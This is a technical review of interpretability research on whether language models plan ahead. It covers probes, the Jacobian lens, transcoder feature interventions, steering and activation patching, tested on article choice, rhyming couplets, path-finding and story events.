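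Researchers trained small models, with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-3, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. The information shared between the prompt and later choices fell quickly, to about a fifth by the tenth token after the first new one.

In the second task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points, in random order, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. On short paths, with two intermediate points, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. On longer paths, with four intermediate points, the shared information stayed fairly high throughout.

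Each puzzle also had two correct paths and a decoy path. None of the three shared any intermediate points. When the model wrote one correct path on a short puzzle, its hidden states from the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On long puzzles, the ratio was 1.45. This fits the idea that hidden states can hold several weighted options before the model writes one.

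This method also depends on a trained component, the network that assigns the codes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues scale each score to the highest in its own experiment, so the curves show how quickly information fades within a task, but their absolute levels can't be compared across experiments. Shared information, like a probe's success, shows only a correlation.

### Answers that appear only after the reasoning

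Xu and colleagues trained probes to read a model's final answer from its hidden states while it was still writing out its reasoning. They used twelve tasks, ranging from general knowledge to logic puzzles, and two models. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, so that its reasoning was short and decisive.

In one task, parity, the model gets a list of digits and must say whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. As the smaller model counted through the list, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance. It passed 90% only at the last counting step. In a puzzle about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could likewise recover the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

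Both models do little better than chance on these two tasks when they answer without written reasoning, so their early hidden states probably contained no answer for a probe to find. The models could still have planned their method early, such as going through the digits one by one.

On easier tasks, early hidden states gave a rough signal of the answer, although it settled only near the end of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues think the model recognises a familiar type of question and makes a rough guess at the answer. Using such signals, they could skip Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on up to 16.2% of questions with little loss of accuracy.

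### Random numbers

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* found that predictions get worse with distance and better as output builds up, but it used a task with very little to plan. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guessed the heights of 60 random British people in a row, from 69 different starting heights.

Two features of the design make the results hard to interpret. The paper tests its regressions on the same 69 sequences used to fit them, and each hidden state has about 4,000 numbers. A penalty on large weights limits chance fits but doesn't remove them. The models also used greedy decoding, so the starting height determined the whole sequence. A hidden state could therefore help predict a distant number just by retaining information about the first one.

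According to the paper, the reach is short because a model's plan is uncertain after human-written text and gradually settles as the model generates its own output. In a second experiment, the models continued lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after genuine samples and 9.4 after its own earlier output, as expected under this explanation. Qwen showed no significant difference at any of the seven means tested.

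### Events in stories

Jung and colleagues studied events rather than tokens. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model, gpt-6-sol, marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the outside world, or some combination of these. Three people checked 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of the events.

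At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. The text-only predictors used embeddings of the story so far. The score is average precision, which measures how well a predictor ranks the true cases above the others. A predictor that uses only a label's frequency scores roughly that frequency. These are the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

| Model | Frequencies only | Best text-only predictor | Probe |
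|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The text-only predictor achieved between 57% and 81% of the probe's improvement over frequencies. Without that control, all of the improvement might have looked like lookahead. The probes beat the frequencies for at least four events ahead, about a third of an average story, but reliably beat the text-only predictors only for the next event. Text-only predictors can use clues in the story, such as a quarrel, which makes later changes between characters more likely.

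Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo by adding the probe's direction for "change between characters" to its hidden states at every token from the end of the prompt onwards. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Doubling the strength had a larger effect but made some stories repetitive.

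In Gemma, whose hidden states gave the highest probe scores, steering in either direction reduced the share of these events and often ruined the text. A direction that predicts well evidently does not always control the output. Even the success with OLMo is weak evidence of a plan, because constant steering towards relationships would change a story whether or not the hidden states already represented a later event. Jung and colleagues point to a more local test, the activation patching that Ma and Rui (2026) applied to rhymes.

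### Why the distances differ

| Study | What it tried to predict | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *Future Lens* | Exact tokens | A few tokens |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, grammar | The model's state before a later token | Down to a fifth after ten tokens |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, paths | The same | To the end of the path |
| Xu and colleagues, parity | The final answer | The last step only |
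| *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* | Random numbers | Falls steeply with distance |
| Jung and colleagues | Types of event | Four or more events, or one with the text-only control |

These distances don't establish a single planning range for language models. They differ partly because a target such as "some change between characters" is much easier to predict than an exact word and can stay likely for pages.

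The result also depends on the task. In path-finding, the right first step depends on where the path ends, so a model that ignored the end would often fail. In the invented grammar, most tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, so training does little to make the model account for tokens further away. In parity, the answer depends on a count that the model can't finish in one pass through its layers.

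Random sampling also limits how accurate a probe can be. Suppose the next word will be "red" with probability 0.6 or "blue" with probability 0.4, and "red" is always followed by "car" and "blue" by "boat". A probe that reads the hidden state before the draw cannot guess the second word correctly more than 60% of the time. If a word depends on the outcome of five such draws, the best guess may be right only 8% of the time. A probe's low accuracy on words far ahead may therefore mean that those words were still undecided.

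### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, the instrument that listed "halfway" and "done" while Claude counted to five, reads words from hidden states without any labelled examples. It starts from cause and effect. If someone changes a hidden state in layer ℓ very slightly, the last layer's hidden states change too, at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

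$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read a hidden state, the program multiplies it by this table, rescales it, and applies the model's usual output step. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form the list.

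Averaging a direction's effect over many texts separates general effects from accidental ones. If a direction raises the logit of "light" by 2 in one text and has no effect in the other 999, its average effect is 0.002. A direction that raises the logit by 0.5 in every text has an average effect of 0.5.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step directly to a middle layer's hidden state. It works well in late layers, but earlier layers use a different internal format, so the result there is often gibberish. Another, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to reveal the next token but miss the intermediate steps that lead to it.

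### Words the model uses but doesn't write

The clearest results concern intermediate concepts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing the rest of the hidden state, the answer changed to 6.

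Across 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the matching answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal before the answer, and that the effect is not simply due to the "spider" direction containing some of the answer "8".

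In one experiment relevant to the secret-word test, the user asked the model in seven prompts to think of something and not reveal it yet. The item the post-trained model eventually named was already at or near the top of the list while the model was reading the request, which usually wasn't true of the base model. So a chat model can represent a likely choice before it is asked to name it. But the list would look the same whether the model had a strong favourite or a settled choice, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep the same item through a long game.

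The lens also found a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it listed "fight" at the start of the next line, before the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", as backward planning requires.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but only the last two words changed in the published example. The researchers also made the exchange at every position, including the one where the model chose "morning". The example therefore doesn't show that the plan at the start of the line led to "morning", since "light" could have made that word more likely at the position where the model chose it.

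### What the lens misses

The lens can only list words that are single tokens, so in a scenario about blackmail it showed the fragments "black" and "ext". It also doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to each other, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens can't detect them.

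A word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't using the information. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. Yet numbers appeared in the list only when the researchers asked for the length.

A word can also be on the list without affecting the task. While Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on the list whatever the question. Replacing it with "French" changed the author Claude named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Each claim about a planned word therefore needs its own intervention.

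### Tests on open models

Anthropic released the code for the lens, and others have tried it on models that anyone can download. *J-Space* (2026) applied it to Gemma-3-4B, a base model with 34 layers, using a version of the spider prompt. "Spiders" topped the lens's list in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the reading on one prompt, but *J-Space* did not perform the swap that would show whether Gemma used the word.

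Averaging an effect over present and later positions hides how far ahead it reaches. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured the effect at each distance separately in six models. An AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously. At most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached the next token, and in the deepest layers only 3% to 6% did. In some middle layers, the effect seemed to level off after about 12 tokens in texts of 128 tokens, but it kept falling in texts of 4,096 tokens, so the short texts had made it look more persistent than it was. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also finds the strongest effects at short distances and at a few particular positions.

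These measurements average a hidden state's influence across sentences. The average at a distance of eight tokens could be small even if a model sometimes plans a word eight tokens ahead, because in other sentences the planned word would be five or twelve tokens away.

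## How to test a short plan: choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

A model that writes "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. An experimenter can look for a representation of "accountant" after the model has processed "is" but before it writes the article, change that representation, and see whether the article changes too.

Hanna and Ameisen show why a probe isn't enough to establish that a model is planning. They had models continue a story with a sentence introducing an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The probes did fairly well for some models. They then replaced all the hidden states at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually still appeared.

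### Finding and changing a feature

The part of each layer that works within a single position is a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The individual numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that reads the same input as the MLP and learns to predict its output through a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token:

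$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \text{predicted output} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here h is the MLP's input, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in z is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. The transcoders for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises. For example, they would label a feature "accountant" if it activates on texts about accounting and raises the logit of "accountant".

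*Circuit Tracing* introduced a way to find which features influence an output. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, adds back whatever the transcoders failed to predict, and holds the attention weights fixed. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by the amount each unit of activation adds to the later feature. If the "accountant" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to a later feature, its direct effect is 2. Hanna and Ameisen found "accountant" features in Qwen-3 14B, the largest model they traced. At the word "is", these features activate features for saying "an", which raise the logit of "an".

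Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that such a graph of effects is incomplete. For example, it omits a feature's influence on the attention weights. Researchers therefore check the graph by intervening on the real model. They change a feature's activation, calculate how much this changes the transcoder's output, and add the difference to the MLP's output. Setting the activation to zero switches the feature off, and multiplying it by five strengthens it. The *circuit-tracer* package handles the tracing, the graphs and the interventions.

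### Why "an" is the informative article

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The described noun takes "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report recall for each article, which is the model's accuracy on the nouns that take that article.

All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". Recall for "an" was above 0.8 only in the 14B model, lower in the 4B and 8B models, and zero in the two smallest, which always wrote "a". When the researchers supplied the correct article, the larger models named the expected noun over 80% of the time and even the smallest did moderately well, so vocabulary wasn't the main obstacle.

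The researchers then identified the features active at "is" that represented the coming noun. They switched these off where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Switching them off lowered the probability of a correct "an", and strengthening them raised it sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect for nouns that take "a". Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help, so the improvement wasn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

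The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. Suppose a model's general preference gives "a" a logit 2 higher than "an", so "a" gets 88% of the probability the two share. If the "accountant" features add 3 to the logit of "an", its share rises to 73%, and switching them off returns it to 12%. Before "therapist", the default is already right, so a correct "a" is weak evidence of planning, and switching off the "therapist" features could leave the article unchanged even in a model that represents the word clearly.

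The 4B and 8B models seem to have part of the mechanism. They had far fewer noun features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an", which may be why strengthening those features helped.

### Two other explanations

The "accountant" feature might raise the logit of "an" directly, perhaps because the two words so often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct effects. These were much weaker, and strengthening the noun features now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those for saying "an". When the researchers strengthened the noun features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is hard to explain if the noun features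 raise the articles' logits directly.

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit that takes several tokens to write, so choosing "an" would just start the unit. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a second task, where this explanation is less plausible. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" before it writes "1". The set has 360 such problems, and one animal remains in 80 of them.

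The models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the two smallest failed. The smallest could do the subtraction but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". Switching off or strengthening the number features again affected only the rarer form, "is". These results weaken the single-unit explanation, although a model could still treat "an accountant" as a unit and "is 1" as two separate choices.

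Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, address the objection more directly by using invented words. In three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted a direction that separates the vectors of words that follow "a" from those of words that follow "an". They fitted it on words whose spelling matches their sound and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It was right in 129 of 132 cases across the three models. They then made up new word vectors and put each into a Chinese sentence for the model to translate. When they varied only the component along this direction, the preferred article switched from "a" to "an".

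A model could not have memorized which article goes with a word it had never seen. But the test gives the model the word in the prompt, whereas the model has to come up with "accountant" itself.

Kim and Lee also intervened just before the article in ordinary Wikipedia text. They trained a map from the hidden state at that position to the model's last hidden state one token later. In the best layers, the map's top five words included the actual next word about 90% of the time. They used the map to find the vowel-or-consonant direction in the earlier hidden state, and changing it flipped 84% to 90% of the articles. The figure was 86% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Similar interventions flipped 75% of articles in French and 66% in Italian.

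The flips occurred in the last layers, where the hidden state is about to produce the article. The direction may therefore encode the choice of article as well as a prediction of the noun's sound. Kim and Lee also kept only passages where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the next word. This selection may explain why such small models succeeded while Qwen-3 1.7B always wrote "a".

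### Spanish and Chinese

Spanish allows a similar test, because a noun's gender determines whether the model should write "el" or "la" before it. On 411 nouns, no Qwen-3 model's recall for "la" exceeded 0.6, and Hanna and Ameisen's interventions had little effect. They found few noun features to change, and these tended to represent the English word, which has no gender. They suggest that Qwen-3 isn't very capable in Spanish.

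Chinese, which the models know well, requires a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Using ten sentences, the researchers suppressed one sentence's noun features and strengthened those from another. The share of attempts that produced the other sentence's measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. When the researchers froze the other features, the effect was about half as large, so direct effects seem to matter more than in English, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

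### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They wrote questions whose answers were nouns, arranged in pairs such as "elephant" and "whale", where one takes "an" and the other "a". For each noun they averaged the hidden states near the end of 13 questions. The steering vector from "elephant" to "whale" is

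$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{whale}} - \bar{h}_{\text{elephant}})$$

and the program adds it in one layer, at one position near the end of a new question.

Steering made the target noun more common in the answers, and the articles shifted in the matching direction in all 23 models. But on questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the target noun still appeared much less often than in answers to its own questions. Maar and colleagues think the answer's representation is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one place affects only part of it.

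The vector could also contain a preference for one article. It comes from the difference between hidden states for questions about elephants, which lead to "an", and questions about whales, which lead to "a". Steering could then change the article directly, and the new article would make the new noun more likely.

In a smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B, researchers tried to separate these possibilities with questions such as how many keys are left if 4 out of 7 are lost. The answer begins "Now there", so the verb comes before the number. On questions where the right answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of answers and "1" in 9.0%. On the keys question alone, the figures were 93% and 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer instead of steering, the model never continued with "1".

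So the steering vector must have affected the number other than through the verb, as we would expect if it contained a representation of the answer. But the test set had only ten questions of each kind, and if they counted equally, the question about keys accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. Steering in the opposite direction, from 1 to 3, often changed the verb (52.8%) but never the number, so there the vector may have acted only on the verb.

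### A procedure for telling planning from improvisation

In all these tests, the researchers knew in advance which later word to look for. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that searches for that word. The procedure uses sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the same hidden numbers they read. After the model has written its answer, the procedure goes back to one token in it and works as follows.

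1. Find a small set of features that together recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction for that token. In Gemma-2-2B, this leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position to examine, out of about 42 million for a text of 100 tokens.
2. Keep the features that raise the logit of a token appearing later in the answer, and group those that point to the same one.
3. Suppress each group and let the model write the rest again. The group counts as planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.
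4. Work backwards to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the later token.
5. Label a feature as improvisation if it affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it.

The procedure gives no verdict if the later token is already in the prompt, or if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

Nainani and colleagues applied the procedure to 60 short Python tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached neither conclusion about the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs of values by the second value, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" were already active eight tokens earlier, when the model wrote the comma that comes before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and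 never wrote "1". They found no planning in the one rhyming couplet they tried.

The conditions in step 3 are easier to meet than they look. Changing the next token often changes the rest of a program, so the later token may disappear for that reason alone. A feature that directly raised the comma's probability could therefore pass the test, and the procedure doesn't freeze the other features to rule this out.

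Another example shows that the labels need checking. The task was to find the n-th tetrahedral number, and the procedure traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. The model hadn't processed "tetrahedral number" at that point, so the hidden state at "find" can't have contained a plan for this formula, even if suppressing a feature there changed the program.

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The procedure found planning in the base model too, sometimes towards the wrong token. In the tetrahedral task, the model had features for both "2" and a minus sign from an incorrect formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to write the correct one. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning, which is training on example instructions and answers, helps the model choose between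 plans that the base model can already form. The base model may also have solved fewer of the planning tasks because they were harder.

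## How to test a longer plan: the last word of a rhyming line

The choice between "a" and "an" tests a plan that reaches one word ahead. Rhyming couplets test a longer plan, because the last word of the first line sets the rhyme for the last word of the second, which the model often writes about eight tokens later. Most experimenters look for a plan at the line break, the token between the two lines, because the model processes it before writing any of the second line.

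### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the couplet. With greedy decoding, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the word "rabbit" back through the network, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active at "it". Those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which then activated features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

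To check this path, they changed the features at the line break and let the model write the line again. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, it ended the line in "habit" much more often. The words before the ending changed too. Maar and colleagues quote one result, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. The trace suggests that in the original line, the "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". The same representation therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, as backward planning requires.

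Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme.

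When the researchers injected the "green" feature, the model built a phrase that put "green" at the end of the line. This placement is informative because the feature responds to the word in all sorts of text, so injecting it might simply have made the model write "green" as soon as possible. The researchers intervened only at the line break, unlike in the experiment that swapped "fight" and "light" with the Jacobian lens.

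Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether their transcoder missed such features in the other poems or the model sometimes writes without a plan. Their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose the published examples from those successes. The detailed results on wording come from one couplet. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the company hasn't released the model or the transcoder.

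The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so the position test also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the features for the rhyme's sound at "it". This matters because most of the later experiments changed the end of the first line instead.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used the same steering technique as in their experiment on questions and articles, but with ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "wing" or with "air". For each family they collected 105 first lines, used 85 to calculate the steering vectors, and kept 20 for testing. The steering vector from one family to another is 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average hidden states at one position in one layer.

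Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 0.2 for lines that rhyme with "wing" and 1.0 for lines that rhyme with "air". The difference is 0.8, so the vector's entry for that number is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the number is 0.3 in a new line that ends in "king", steering raises it to 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5.

They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and kept whichever layer and position worked best. In nearly all 23 models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. Steering also changed the wording before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

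A change in the earlier words doesn't show that they prepare for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore added a regeneration test:

1. Let the model write a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. Delete the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. Let the model supply a last word, without any steering, and check whether it belongs to the original rhyme family.

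The model no longer has the first line in its input, so if it still tends to write "trick" or "brick", the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. Some words from that rhyme family would appear by chance, and the researchers estimated how many from the average frequency of the other families. Suppose 1,000 shortened lines produce 120 words from the original family and an average of 15 from each of the others. The original family then appears eight times as often as expected by chance.

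Every model scored above chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Larger models and those with post-training generally scored higher.

The regeneration test has a weakness because words that rhyme can also share a subject. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" may often be about darkness and the moon. A model that just stays on the subject will write a second line about darkness, and "night" will then be a likely last word even without the first line. Averaging over many lines doesn't remove the subject from the steering vector if most of the lines share it. The researchers reduced the problem by replacing training lines in which one ending dominated, and some rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "ship",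 have no obvious common subject. But the estimate of chance comes from other rhyme families, so it doesn't distinguish a model that prepares for a rhyme from one that just stays on the subject.

### How Qwen-3 finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen came to a more sceptical conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the same five models write the second lines. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

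They then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, most of the second line showed little sign of planning. For example, Qwen-3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These features directed attention to the end of the first line, which brought features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, where they eventually produced "laid".

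Interventions supported this account. Early in the second line, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for an approaching line end. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, although the test used only couplets that had rhymed before the intervention.

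To test for planning, researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, which the researchers count as forward planning.

The test for backward planning used two versions of each second line, one written normally and one written under steering towards a new rhyme. The model was given both versions with the last word removed and completed them while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the steered wording had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered version. The steering had changed the wording, but the rates were about the same.

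Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, and their regeneration test was positive. The two results are compatible because the regeneration test is more sensitive, so a weak form of preparation could pass it and fail Hanna and Ameisen's test. Without the first line or any steering, wording that leads even slightly towards the rhyme can raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept both in place, so the wording had to add to a rhyme signal that was already strong. Their features also captured only part of the model's information about rhyme.

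With the steering switched off, Qwen-3 ended the steered lines in the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. This difference may mean that the original wording prepared for its rhyme. But the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, which raises the second figure whether or not the model planned ahead.

The researchers did find signs of shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active in Qwen-3 14B before it wrote a phrase such as "in the night". The researchers also strengthened such features while the models continued sentences from children's stories. Sometimes the models fitted the new word into a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". In Qwen-3 14B, about 10% of attempts produced the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words. The largest models may therefore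 prepare a phrase of a few words without preparing a whole line.

### Reading and replacing the state at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first asked whether a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, then whether the model used the information there.

They began with a control on ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of documents, and trained probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes on every layer of all three models did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

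The main test used probes trained on couplets whose first lines came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and whose second lines came from the model under study. The rhyme word was about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet the probes predicted it far better than ordinary text at that distance. This control shows that the models don't represent every token eight places ahead equally well, but it doesn't show that the models had already chosen the rhyme. A predictor that saw only the text could guess "night" fairly often from a first line ending in "fright", and ordinary text rarely contains such a strong clue.

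A second, more useful comparison is between a probe's accuracy at the line break and its accuracy at the first word of the second line. The model has at least as much text to work with at the first word, so if the probe does better at the line break, the information must be easier to read there. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The biggest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear advantage, but those with up to 8 billion parameters didn't.

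To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching. Steering adds an average difference to a hidden state, while patching replaces the hidden state with one from another run. In the earlier numerical example, steering raised 0.3 to 1.5. Patching would replace the 0.3 with the value the model computed for one line ending in "air", say 0.9. With patching, an experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength, and the new value is one the model really produces.

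The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While the model completed the first prompt, they inserted a hidden state from its run on the second. In one successful case, the model ended the next line with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", although the prompt still ended in "fright". The table shows how often the ending switched when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

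| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The other ten models scored between 0% and 7% at the line break. For most of these models, patching at the last word did change the rhyme, so the low scores at the line break aren't simply a failure of the method. Inserting zeros or the hidden state from an unrelated sentence at the last word almost never produced the new rhyme.

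In Gemma-3-27B, patching the state at the last word one layer at a time worked well in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the state at the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. So the model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break around layer 30 and then read it mainly from there. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, patching worked at the last word throughout the network but did not work at the line break in any layer.

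### The five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui next looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that do the copying. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by their attention weight from the line break to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their weight on that word.

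Replacing the outputs of the top three heads together still did almost nothing, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. These outputs could have differed for reasons other than the last word's hidden state. To isolate its effect, the researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced by that of "fear", and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they inserted only those outputs into a run of the unaltered "fright" prompt. The ending switched to rhyme with "fear" in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole hidden state in the best layer.

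Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did heads that attend to the comma, which makes it hard to explain the result as a general disturbance. However, all the patching results rest on five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. At the best layer, the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally relies on the state at the line break or responds to it only when someone has replaced it.

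Maar and colleagues tested this in the same model, Gemma3 27B, by blocking attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed well when it could use either one and failed when it could use neither. It scored best on the regeneration test when both were available. The line break therefore contributes to normal writing, but the last word can substitute for it.

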